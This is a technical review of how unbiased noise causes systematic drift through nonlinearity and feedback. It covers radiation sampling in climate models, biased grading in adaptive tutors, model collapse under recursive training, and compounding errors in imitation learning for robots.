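Pincus and Stevens, in *Bringing climate physics (better radiation) to cloud models and the MMF*, note that a full calculation every N steps takes as much computation as 1/N of the calculation at every step. Their method, Monte Carlo spectral integration, is an extreme case of the second option. At each step and in each column, it picks one spectral interval at random, calculates the flux for that interval alone, and scales the result up to represent the whole spectrum. Its errors still average to zero, but they are much larger than McICA's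 because McICA covers every interval in each calculation.

The method worked in large-eddy simulations, fine-scale models with grid boxes 10 to 100 metres wide. In simulations of low marine cloud, the cloud height, the amount of water and the energy of the turbulence developed as they did with the full calculation, even when the method used a single interval per step.

Jakub and Mayer (2016), in *3-D radiative transfer in large-eddy simulations*, tested whether the errors had to be independent from column to column. Their radiation solver lets light travel sideways between columns, so all columns must use the same spectral interval at any given step. As a result, the errors no longer differ at random between neighbours. They repeated the marine-cloud simulation with this restriction. The average water content of the clouds fluctuated more from step to step, but the clouds and turbulence developed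 in much the same way. Random temperature changes of up to half a degree had a similar effect.

They also ran the full spectrum with a different solver, which they consider about as good as the original. This changed the simulation more than the shared random errors did, and it introduced a bias in cloud height. The experiment did not match the two disturbances in size, so it can't show how much noise does as much harm as a given bias. It also covers only a few hours of simulated time. It does suggest that independence in time can be enough to limit the harm from random errors, even when all the columns share each error.

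Random sampling was harder to use in global models than in fine-scale ones. Pincus and Stevens (2013), in *Paths to accuracy for radiation parameterizations in atmospheric models*, found that purely random sampling is a poor choice when the land surface temperature can change. Some random samples change that temperature so much, and for so long, that they affect the rest of the simulation. Global models also tend to contain more strongly nonlinear parameterizations than fine-scale models, so equal and opposite errors are less likely to cancel.

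Their remedy was to group the spectral intervals into teams of equal size, with each interval in exactly one team, and draw a whole team at random. The grouping limits the largest error in the surface flux. For example, suppose four intervals contribute 40, 30, 20 and 10 W/m², totalling 100 W/m². Drawing one interval and multiplying by four gives 160, 120, 80 or 40. Pairing 40 with 10 and 30 with 20, then drawing a pair and multiplying by two, gives 100 every time. Both methods are unbiased, but drawing pairs adds no noise. Real intervals do not balance this exactly, and clouds change their contributions.

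In *Paths to accuracy for radiation for global models*, Pincus describes a test of this method in the global model ECHAM6. The test compared 30-day forecasts, starting on 1 April of each year from 1976 to 2004, with reference forecasts that calculated the full radiation at every step. For the same amount of computation, the teams produced errors about as large as those from infrequent full calculations. Replacing errors that follow the weather with random ones did not clearly improve accuracy, because the random errors were so large at the surface.

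A trial in ECMWF forecasts of up to ten days was more encouraging. *Impact of a spectral sampling technique for radiation* tested several combinations of spectral and temporal sampling against observations from weather stations. Calculating fewer spectral intervals, but more often and on a finer grid, could reduce forecast errors, particularly over terrain that a coarse radiation grid smooths out and on calm nights when the air near the ground mixes little.

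## How unbiased noise becomes a systematic shift

In the six climate models that Barker and colleagues compared, radiation noise affected low cloud and surface temperature most, even though the noise averaged to zero. In a linear system, its effects would also have averaged to zero. But clouds, melting snow, pass-or-fail grading and a model that trains repeatedly on its own output all respond nonlinearly.

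### Curves and thresholds

Let f(x) be a system's response to an input x, and let e be noise in that input, with an average of zero and a variance of s². If the noise is small,

**f(x+e) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)·e + ½f″(x)·e²**

where f′ is the slope of the response and f″ is its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Averaging over many uses removes the middle term, because e averages to zero. The last term remains, because e² is never negative and averages to s². This leaves

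**average shift ≈ ½f″(x)·s²**

The fraction of sunlight that a cloud reflects is a curved function of its optical thickness τ, roughly τ/(τ+13). At a thickness of 13, the cloud reflects 50 percent. If the thickness is 18 half the time and 8 the other half, the cloud reflects 58.1 percent and 38.1 percent. The average is 48.1 percent, which is 1.9 percentage points lower than at a constant thickness of 13, and the formula for the shift gives nearly the same answer. Räisänen and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in cloud data from two models. In data from the ECHAM5 climate model, allowing for uneven cloud within each grid box reduced the global average sunlight reflected by clouds by 2.2 watts per square metre (W/m²). In data from a model with finer clouds, the reduction was 5.5 W/m².

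McICA handles this curve correctly because it calculates the radiation for each cloud state before averaging. Any shift from its noise must come from how the rest of the climate model responds to noisy heating.

The shift depends on the square of the noise, so halving the noise cuts the shift to a quarter. The shift also acts in the same direction at every step, so a loop amplifies it as it would a bias. In the simple loop with a = 0.9 and s = 1, the state fluctuates with a variance of about 5.3. A slight curvature of −0.01 turns these fluctuations into an average push of ½ × (−0.01) × 5.3, or about −0.026 per step. The loop multiplies a constant push by 10, so the state settles about 0.26 too low on average, as it would in a linear loop with a bias of −0.026.

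The curvature formula does not work at a threshold, where the response has a sharp corner. In a tank of water with waves on its surface, a wave that rises above the rim spills water, but a trough of the same size brings none back. If the waves follow a bell curve with standard deviation s and the rim is level with the average surface, the average overflow is 0.4s. Raising the rim by 2s reduces the average overflow to 0.0085s. If the waves then double in size and the rim stays at this new height, the overflow becomes about 20 times as large. A system near a threshold can seem insensitive to ordinary noise but respond strongly when that noise doubles.

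Williams (2012), in *Climatic impacts of stochastic fluctuations in air–sea fluxes*, describes a similar threshold in the upper ocean. Cooling makes surface water denser, so it sinks and mixes with colder water below, which deepens the ocean's well-mixed top layer. Warming cannot undo this mixing because it makes surface water lighter, which keeps it at the surface.

Williams tested the idea in a coupled model of the atmosphere and ocean, with one control run and two noisy runs of 100 years each. In the noisy runs, he multiplied either the heat or the fresh water entering the ocean by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, with a new number for every grid box every three hours. In the Pacific just north of the equator, the mixed layer was 33.4 metres deep in the control run, 1.0 metre deeper with noisy heat, and 0.8 metres deeper with noisy fresh water. The sea surface along the warmest part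 of the tropics cooled by up to a few tenths of a degree, and the trade winds weakened by 3 to 6 percent. The noise also increased El Niño's temperature swings.

These errors were unbiased, random and uncorrelated, as the rule from radiation modelling requires. But they acted at the ocean surface rather than in the air, and over a century rather than the length of a forecast.

### Radiation noise and low cloud

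Räisänen, Barker and Cole (2005), in *The Monte Carlo Independent Column Approximation’s Conditional Random Noise*, ran five experiments with the Community Atmosphere Model (CAM) of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. Strong noise reduced low cloud over the oceans, especially in the tropics, within a couple of days. Simple methods of reducing the noise almost eliminated this change. Barker and Cole report that the Canadian climate model was essentially insensitive even to large noise, so the shift depends on the host system as well as on the noise.

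In the more detailed 2007 tests in ECHAM5, Räisänen and colleagues ran three ensembles that differed only in their amount of noise. Each consisted of ten six-year simulations that used observed sea-surface temperatures from 1985 to 1990 and calculated radiation every two hours. The reference ensemble took many samples of the clouds to keep the noise low. The second used an ordinary version of McICA that draws only from the cloudy part of each column. The third used a single random subcolumn for the whole spectrum to make the noise as large as possible. This method was also of practical interest because the climate model of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies had used essentially the same one.

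The first two rows of the table give the typical error of a single calculation. The other rows give averages over the last five years, and their last two columns show differences from the reference ensemble.

| | Reference | Ordinary McICA | Deliberately noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in surface flux, W/m² | 4.8 | 25.0 | 52.2 |
| Noise in air heating, K per day | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| Low cloud, fraction of sky | 0.364 | −0.001 | −0.013 |
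| Shortwave cloud effect, W/m² | −58.24 | +0.20 | +1.56 |
| Air temperature near the surface, K | 287.74 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

The shortwave cloud effect is the change that clouds make to the sunlight the planet absorbs. It is negative because clouds reflect light, so a shift of +1.56 W/m² means they reflected that much less. Some of the largest losses of low cloud, between 5 and 9 percent of the sky, were off California, Peru and Namibia, where sheets of low cloud cover the ocean for much of the year. Räisänen and colleagues considered the ordinary version's shift of 0.20 W/m² too small to matter in practice.

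The relative sizes of the two shifts roughly match the curvature formula. If the response depends on noise in the heating of the air, the formula predicts that the larger shift is 8.7 times the smaller, based on the squared heating errors minus the reference ensemble's own small noise. The measured ratio is 1.56/0.20, or 7.8. Two shifts are too few to confirm a square law, and the noise in the surface flux fits it less well.

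Räisänen and colleagues propose a feedback to explain the loss of cloud. Low clouds persist partly because they radiate heat away from their tops, which keeps the air cool and moist. Noise disrupts this cooling and some cloud disappears, which reduces the cooling further. As in CAM, the loss appeared within days, along with warmer and drier air.

They call this only a partial explanation. Noise also sometimes strengthens the cooling, which could start the same feedback in the opposite direction and produce more cloud, and they write that it is unclear why cloud loss dominates. In terms of the formula, they measured the effect of a negative curvature but did not explain why the curvature is negative.

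Snow may provide another threshold. In the noisiest ensemble, snow over Russia melted slightly earlier in spring, and bare ground absorbs more sunlight than snow. But the researchers could not tell whether earlier melting caused the higher temperatures there or resulted from them.

### When the ocean can respond

In all these ECHAM5 runs, sea surface temperature was an input, so extra sunlight could not warm the ocean. This kept the change in near-surface air temperature to 0.05 K or less. Räisänen and colleagues removed this restriction by connecting ECHAM5 to a mixed-layer ocean model, which treats the upper ocean as a layer of water that stores heat. They simulated at least 70 years in each experiment and, for comparison, made two small systematic changes to the model.

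| Change to the model | Global warming near the surface |
|---|---|
| Ordinary McICA noise | 0.33 K |
| Deliberately excessive noise | 1.92 K |
| Cloud droplets 0.1 micrometres larger | 0.31 K |
| Sun 0.2 percent brighter | 0.38 K |

The noise from an ordinary version of McICA warmed the model almost as much as making the sun 0.2 percent brighter would have. The loss of low cloud let in more sunlight, which warmed the ocean, and the warming removed more low cloud. In the noisiest experiment, the loss of low cloud was 1.3 percent of the sky when ocean temperatures were fixed and 2.4 percent when the ocean could warm. This version of the model was unusually sensitive, warming by 4.5 to 5 degrees for a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the same shift in cloud would probably warm most models less. The 14-day runs of Barker and colleagues were too short to show this ocean warming.

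Modellers can compensate for a steady shift by adjusting other parts of the model. Strommen, Christensen and colleagues show how large the adjustment might need to be in *Progress towards a probabilistic Earth system model* (2019). They added three kinds of zero-average noise to the EC-Earth climate model and ran each version five times for 20 years, with fixed ocean temperatures. Unlike McICA noise, this noise was correlated over hundreds of kilometres and up to 30 days.

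One scheme multiplied the combined effect of the model's parameterizations by a random factor, which reduced the energy entering the surface by 0.8 W/m². Another applied separate random factors to processes such as radiation and turbulence, which reduced it by 1.7 W/m². The third disturbed the flow of water through soil and increased it by only about 0.1 W/m². The model adjusted to the first scheme within about a month, and the shift then stayed roughly constant.

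Some of the shifts made the model more realistic. The first scheme almost removed its average error in cloud cover, and the second reduced its errors in rainfall and temperature. But modellers had tuned EC-Earth without noise to give a realistic energy balance, and both schemes upset that balance. Strommen and colleagues conclude that adding such noise will typically require fully retuning the model.

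The direction of a shift was also hard to predict. The first scheme reduced cloud at every level, while the second slightly increased low cloud. We can't predict which way noise will move a host system just from knowing that the system is nonlinear.

### Noise in the inputs of an ocean emulator

Learned components can also have curved responses. *Transfer Learning for Emulating Ocean Climate Variability across CO2 forcing* (Dheeshjith, Subel and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained to predict the next day's surface currents and temperature from today's values, the wind and the air temperature. The network then ran on its own predictions for several years, with wind and air temperature taken from a stored simulation. The researchers added new random noise to these two inputs every day to imitate errors from an imperfect atmosphere model.

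Noise equal to 5 or 25 percent of each input's natural standard deviation caused no significant loss of accuracy. At 100 percent, the ocean's average temperature and kinetic energy developed a large bias. The curvature formula would predict this pattern, because noise at 25 percent has only a sixteenth of the variance of noise at 100 percent. But inputs with noise at 100 percent are also unlike anything in the training data, so the network may have failed because they were unfamiliar. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

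Even at the highest noise level, the emulator reproduced the timing of El Niño and of slow temperature swings in the Atlantic. The indices for these patterns measure departures from the usual temperature over large areas. A constant bias therefore has little effect on them, and a test based only on such indices would have missed the failure.

### Errors that can only go one way

When a grader marks answers as right or wrong, its errors can only lower the score of a correct answer or raise the score of a wrong one. Suppose it reverses 5 percent of its verdicts at random. If a learner answers 80 percent of questions correctly, the grader wrongly fails 4 percent of all answers and wrongly passes 1 percent, so the learner appears to get 77 percent right. These errors cancel only if the learner gets exactly half the questions right.

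*Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) simulates a tutoring system whose grading errors all go in the same direction. After each answer, the tutor updates its estimate of the learner's ability and chooses the next question to match. Learners improve most when a question's difficulty is close to their true ability. A fifth of the 10,000 simulated learners represent people who write non-standard English, and the grader marks a random 5 percent of their correct answers as wrong. It makes no mistakes with the other learners.

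Both groups started with the same average ability. After 100 questions, average ability was 0.884 in the affected group and 0.922 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tutor's estimates were further apart, at 0.593 and 0.682. Both estimates were too low because they lagged behind the learners' improvement, but the grader's errors widened the gap. The tutor gave the affected learners easier questions, from which they learned less.

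Kamalov and colleagues also analysed a simplified version with a sharp threshold, in which learners stop learning when questions are too far below their ability. They proved that affected learners' ability declines once the error rate exceeds a critical value, about 4 percent with their settings. At lower error rates, these learners get easier questions but still improve. In the full simulation, learning tapers off gradually and there is no sudden break, but the harm still accelerates as the error rate rises. Tripling the error rate from 5 to 15 percent almost quadrupled the gap in ability, from 0.038 to 0.147.

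When the tutor estimated ability with a neural network instead of the simple estimator, the affected group still got easier questions, but no gap in ability appeared until the error rate reached about 15 percent.

There is little evidence that real graders make such mistakes. Kamalov and colleagues wrote 40 correct answers in both standard English and second-language English and gave them to three small language models to grade. Two models rejected none of the second-language answers. The third rejected two and was less confident about the second-language version in 95 percent of the pairs, which suggests a small systematic shift that only occasionally changes a pass to a fail.

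The remedy also works in only one direction, upward. When a learner has stayed behind the rest for several questions, the tutor asks a slightly harder one, and a correct answer raises the tutor's estimate of the learner's ability to at least that question's level. This offset the grader's downward push and reduced the gap in ability from 0.038 to 0.003. Choosing a tenth of the questions at random reduced it only to 0.035.

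### Retraining on a model's own samples

A process that is right on average at every step can still go wrong in almost every run. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and each round multiplies it by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the expected value stays at 1. But one rise and one fall together multiply the quantity by 0.75, so after five of each it is about 0.24. A few runs with many rises keep the average at 1 while the typical run shrinks towards zero.

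*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the same thing happens when a model learns from its own output. The paper's simplest continuous model is a Gaussian, or bell curve, defined by its mean and variance. In each round, the program draws n samples from the current curve, estimates the mean and variance from them, and uses these estimates to define the next curve. It estimates the variance with the standard unbiased formula, so the expected variance stays the same from round to round.

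Let V be the variance after a given round. The next round multiplies V by a random factor C, which has an average of 1 and a variance of 2/(n−1). It is easier to follow the logarithm of V, because each round simply adds ln C to it. The logarithm has a curvature of −1 at C = 1, so the curvature formula gives

**average of ln C ≈ ½ × (−1) × 2/(n−1) = −1/(n−1)**

The typical variance therefore shrinks by a fraction of about 1/(n−1) per round. With n = 100, it halves in about 69 rounds. Suresh and colleagues prove that each chain's variance approaches zero with probability 1. As it does, the mean settles at an arbitrary value.

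An estimator with an obvious bias is not much worse than an unbiased one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) covers both kinds, including the case of estimating the upper end of a range from the largest of n samples. This estimate is always too low because the largest sample can never exceed the true upper end.

If each round drew 100 new samples from the range estimated in the last one, the range would typically halve in about 69 rounds. With the unbiased method, the width of the Gaussian (the square root of its variance) takes about 137 rounds to halve, only about twice as long.

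When the data are words instead of numbers, chance can remove a rare word permanently. A model that learns how often each word occurs will sometimes generate a batch of text without a particular rare word. The next model, trained on that text, gives the word a probability of zero, so no later model can recover it. Suresh and colleagues show that a word that occurs λ times in the original text has a chance of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k) of surviving k rounds. A word that occurs 10 times therefore has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving 10 rounds. Over many more rounds, its chance of survival falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

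Researchers call this model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of models only on the previous generation's output. Suresh and colleagues report that Shumailov's team observed collapse in language models and two other kinds of generative model, and that the rarest kinds of data disappeared over successive generations.

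Sampling noise is only part of the cause. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other sources of error that build up over the generations: the limits of what a model can represent and of how well training fits it. More samples reduce the sampling noise but do not remove these errors. Suresh and colleagues expect collapse from sampling noise alone to be slow. With a million samples per round, the Gaussian's variance would take about 690,000 rounds to halve.

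### Keeping the original data

Shumailov and colleagues' design discards all earlier data in every round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) objected that developers need not do this. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Entity Ranking under Iterative Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2026) describes their alternative, which keeps the original data in the training set and adds each generation's output. Suresh and colleagues report that this avoided collapse in experiments with several kinds of generative model.

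The Gaussian example shows why keeping data from earlier rounds helps. If every round adds n samples to a growing pool, the new samples make up only 1/k of the pool in round k. Their noise has 1/k² of the effect on the variance of the estimate that it would have without the earlier data, and the typical shrinkage falls by about the same factor. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so with n = 100 the total shrinkage stays at a percent or two, however many rounds follow.

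Drawing more samples each time while discarding the old ones is less effective than accumulating the data, where steady additions are enough to preserve the variance. If the old samples are discarded and the number drawn grows in proportion to k, the losses add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, a sum that grows without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the variance survives in this setting only if the sample grows faster than linearly, which corrects an earlier claim by Alemohammad and colleagues that the variance collapses however fast the sample grows.

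Later work examines how much real data a training loop needs. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that models stay within a stable region if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. But *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) shows that repeated Gaussian fitting can avoid collapse even when the share of real data falls towards zero. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a broader class of simple models.

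These results are compatible because the first gives a condition that is sufficient but may not be necessary. The analysis of vanishing real data uses a recursion with the same form as the simple loop equation, in which the new deviation is λ times the old one plus a new error that averages to zero. If a share λ of each round's data comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh real data, the real data pull the estimate back towards an outside reference, as the magnetometers do in Woodman's navigation unit. This pull must stay strong if the noise in each round stays the same size, but a weaker pull can be enough if the noise shrinks because the samples grow.

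Fresh data are less effective against a systematic fitting error that recurs in every round. In the simple loop, such an error builds up to 1/(1−λ) times its original size. It doubles if half of each round's data are real and grows tenfold if a tenth are.

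## How a controller's errors change the inputs it receives

A controller changes its inputs many times a second, whereas a model that retrains on its own samples changes them once per round. If a learned driver steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from an unusual angle, and the driver must act on a view that may be rare or absent in its training data. Its next error is likely to be larger, which takes the car to an even less familiar position.

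Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs in a component's training data and the inputs it receives in use. The component's errors then tend to grow with the deviation, which can make a stable loop unstable, as it did in the simple loop.

### What one mistake can cost

Much of the theory concerns imitation learning, in which a program records an expert's actions and trains a policy (a rule that turns observations into actions) to reproduce them. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as ordinary training examples. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that this violates learning theory's usual assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. They showed that the guarantee on a policy's performance then worsens with the square of the task's length.

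The policy's error rate, e, is how often its action differs from the expert's on states that the expert visits. If the task lasts T steps and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by at most T²e. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that this bound is tight, because on some problems the extra loss does grow in proportion to T²e.

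With T = 100 and e = 0.01, the policy would make one mistake per run on average if it always saw the expert's states, but the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, a mistake at every step. The policy can reach this bound because e is an average over the whole task. A policy that is always wrong at the first step and always right on the expert's other 99 states has an error rate of 0.01. If it never recovers from the first mistake, it never reaches those 99 states and can be wrong at every step.

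The damage is smaller if the errors are spread evenly over the task, but it still depends on what follows a mistake:

| Consequence of a mistake | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None, so the next state is the expert's | 1 |
| Every action is wrong until a second slip puts the policy back on track | 29 |
| Every later action is wrong | 37 |
| Every later action is wrong, and all the error falls on the first step | 100 |

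The figure of 29 comes from a formula that Ross and colleagues attribute to Kääriäinen (2006). The formula applies to a program that predicts a sequence using its own last output as input. An offline test on the expert's states would score all four policies at 99 percent.

### Corrections on the learner's own states

Collecting more demonstrations does not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off at any point. With behaviour cloning, the controller's driving did not improve when it was trained on more laps of human driving. The laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake.

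Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then drives, and the expert supplies the correct action for each state the policy reaches. DAgger adds these corrections to the existing data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats the process. With one lap of new data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

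In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's policy also got stuck in the early rounds, but those rounds supplied the missing examples.

The guarantee for DAgger depends on how well the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Over T steps, a policy with error rate e on its own states then has a total cost at most uTe higher than the expert's. For T = 100 and e = 0.01, this bound is 1 if u is 1, and 5 if u is 5. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u is 100 and the bound is 100.

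The error rate in this formula is also harder to keep low, because it is measured on the states the learner visits instead of those the expert visits. Keeping it low requires some policy of the chosen type that can imitate the expert well on all the states that come up during training. The full result for DAgger adds a constant to the bound and needs a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. It also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for deep neural networks. In practice, the main burden is the time the expert must spend.

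Ross and colleagues also tested a much weaker loop. A program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. Training on correct previous letters gave 83.6 percent accuracy, and DAgger raised it to 85.5 percent. They point out that the program's own predictions affected only a small part of its input, which made instability less of a problem than in the games.

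### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The T²e bound counts each action as right or wrong. This works for pressing a button, but a learned steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example of a learner whose typical error after n examples is proportional to 1/n, but whose answer is never exactly right. Its error rate e is therefore 1, which makes the bound useless.

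Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when actions are continuous, the size of an error can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies out both under the expert's control and with no control. In their examples, the error in use is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the best achievable error on the expert's states, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130.

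The result covers policies that are smooth, have no memory, and add the same kind of randomness, if any, in every state. It holds for every method that learns such a policy from demonstrations alone.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two variables, x and z. In the relevant demonstrations, x stays at zero, so they never show how the expert would respond if x moved. They do show the expert cancelling the influence of z on x. With one choice of numbers, a learner that copies this faces one of two loops:

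**x(t+1) = (1.5 + q)·x(t)  or  x(t+1) = (−0.875 + q)·x(t)**

Here q is the learner's own response to x. The expert would use q = −1.5 in the system on the left and q = 0.875 in the one on the right, removing a deviation in one step in each case. The learner doesn't know which system it is in, so its best compromise is q ≈ −0.31. This multiplies the size of a deviation by about 1.19 per step in both systems, doubling it every four steps. Both systems would be stable without any control. In the system on the left, z normally stabilizes x, but copying the expert removes this effect.

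In simulations of a system built on this idea, the cloned policy performed worse as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies over long runs.

These worst cases do not show that a typical robot behaves this way. The worst case is more severe if the system is unstable without control, because the growth can then be at least proportional to 2ᴴ for any policy that learns only from demonstrations, even one with memory. However, Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations cover enough of the space around the expert's usual path.

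### Chunks, delays and deliberate noise

Many robot policies now predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out part or all of it before taking another observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. During a chunk, the policy does not respond to its own deviations, so the system has time to damp them. With long enough chunks, the policy's error when it controls the system is at most a constant multiple of its error on the expert's states, however long the task.

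A robot arm often has this stability because a fast low-level controller moves it to each commanded position and holds it there. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the controller's strength, set by its gains, changes the way imitation errors build up.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during data collection. The robot carries out the disturbed action, but the dataset stores the action the expert intended. The demonstrations then include small deviations and the expert's responses to them. Unlike DAgger, this method requires only one round of data collection.

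Some demonstrations must stay free of noise. Zhang and colleagues show that training only on noisy ones can leave a squared error proportional to C²σ⁴, where C measures the curvature of the expert's policy and σ is the size of the noise. The error itself is therefore proportional to Cσ², as is the shift that unbiased noise causes in any curved response.

Another approach rounds continuous actions to a limited set of values, so the controller can match the expert exactly again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this method. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself grow exponentially, so the rounding must be fine enough.

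Researchers disagree about how much of the practical benefit of chunks comes from limiting the growth of errors. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunks with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts in simulation:

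| Tasks | Single action | Chunks | Delayed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90, a set of 90 manipulation tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 |
| Hanging a tool on a frame | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 |

The delayed policy makes as many decisions as the single-action policy, so its success cannot come from making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that delays and chunks can limit the growth of errors equally well, which they attribute to older observations containing less of the policy's own accumulated error. They suggest that chunks still have an advantage in tasks like tool hanging because a chunking policy learns to predict each action from several different earlier observations, which has an averaging effect.

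Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put more weight on the demonstrators' memory. A person may pause for a second before pulling a drawer, and a policy given only the latest one or two images cannot determine how long the pause has lasted. With automated experts that had no memory, policies that took a new observation after every action generally did best. In one furniture-assembly task, removing the expert's memory changed the best chunk length much more than DAgger-style corrections did. Policies given a long enough history no longer benefited from executing actions in chunks.

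Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit from chunks in the tool-hanging task even when the policy could see the full state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a small training set may have made compounding errors unusually important in that task. Zhang and colleagues used 50 or 100 demonstrations, while Zeng and colleagues used at least 200.

Both groups judged policies by running them. Lazzati and colleagues found that, on several tasks, single-action and chunking policies predicted held-out human actions about equally well but had very different success rates. *Physical AI* notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in a closed loop.

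### How much weight a policy gives a noisy reading

The theory above mostly assumes that the policy sees the true state. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) examines a case where the policy's reading of the state contains errors. The study used two simulated tasks, fitting a square nut onto a peg and moving a can, with 200 human demonstrations of each. Malili added independent random noise to the object's position in every training observation but left the readings of the robot's own position exact. Malili then trained two kinds of network on these data: a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and a plain feed-forward network.

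People steer the robot's hand towards the object, so the position of the hand gives information about where the object is. Malili calls this information an anchor. Let V be the variance of the anchor's error and s² the variance of the noise in the reading. The most accurate way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which gives the reading a weight of

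**α = (1/s²) / (1/s² + 1/V) = V/(V + s²)**

If α is 0.25, a 10 mm change in the reading changes the policy's estimate by 2.5 mm. Malili measured α offline by shifting the object's reported position by 5 mm in recorded situations, then dividing the resulting change in the policy's action by the change for a policy trained without noise.

V, the variance of the anchor's error, is hard to estimate. Standard statistical models of the nut demonstrations give a typical anchor error of about 30 mm, so with 12 mm of noise, α = 900/(900 + 144) = 0.86. The diffusion policies had an α of only 0.23, the value that an anchor error of about 6.5 mm would give. The feed-forward network's α rose from 0.36 with 50 demonstrations to 0.60 with 200, probably because a network trained on few examples fits them much more closely than it fits new cases.

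Malili therefore calculated V from policies trained with 12 mm of noise and used it to predict α at other noise levels. Across ten predictions, recorded before the tests, the average error was 0.025. The standard statistical calculation was off by 0.37 on average. The table shows the diffusion policies on the can task, with their success rates when the readings were perfect:

| Training noise, mm | Predicted α | Measured α | Success rate |
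|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.542 | 0.527 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 0.359 | 0.354 | 0.76 |
| 12 | used to find V | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 18 | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.38 |
| 24 | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.22 |

Another possible explanation was that the policies had no anchor and overestimated the noise, and so aimed towards the object's average position. Even with perfect readings, they would then be biased by 37 to 75 percent of the object's distance from that average, but the measured bias was 0.3 to 5 percent.

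### Why a constant offset gets through

A low α would protect against bad readings during a demonstration, because a person who can see the object controls the hand. It doesn't give the same protection when the policy controls the hand, because the hand's position then reflects the policy's own earlier estimates, including their errors.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the anchor is exactly the policy's previous estimate. Each new estimate is then (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the reading, which is the simple loop with a = 1 − α. A constant offset in the reading adds α times its size at each step, and the loop multiplies this by 1/(1 − a) = 1/α, so the estimate ends up wrong by the whole offset. With α = 0.25, an offset of 10 mm causes an error of 2.5 mm after one update, 7.6 mm after five and 9.4 mm after ten. Independent noise in the reading partly averages out, and its typical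 effect settles at 38 percent of its original size.

Malili's own argument does not depend on this model. A policy's readings might all place the can 10 mm too far left. Until the gripper touches the can, the policy then receives exactly the inputs it would receive if the can were 10 mm further left. A policy able to reach the can after it has been moved will therefore reach 10 mm too far left, just as a controller with integral action passes on its sensor's offset in full.

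Fast noise is different because successive readings carry new information. If a policy sees n frames with independent noise, the noise variance in the formula for α falls from s² to s²/n. For diffusion policies on the nut task, the average α over all three directions rose from 0.19 with one frame to 0.49 with four. When the noise had a correlation of 0.78 from one step to the next, α rose only from 0.27 to 0.41. The policies trained without noise also averaged over readings, probably because they acted in chunks. The tests did not show that the anchor added further averaging.

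In the closed-loop test, Malili applied a constant 10 mm offset and recorded the position of the robot's hand when the gripper first closed. Of the 24 noise-trained policies, 15 met criteria fixed in advance for being competent and having an α low enough for the test to be informative. In all 15, the hand shifted by a larger fraction of the offset than α, though for one, a diffusion policy on the nut task, the uncertainty range included α.

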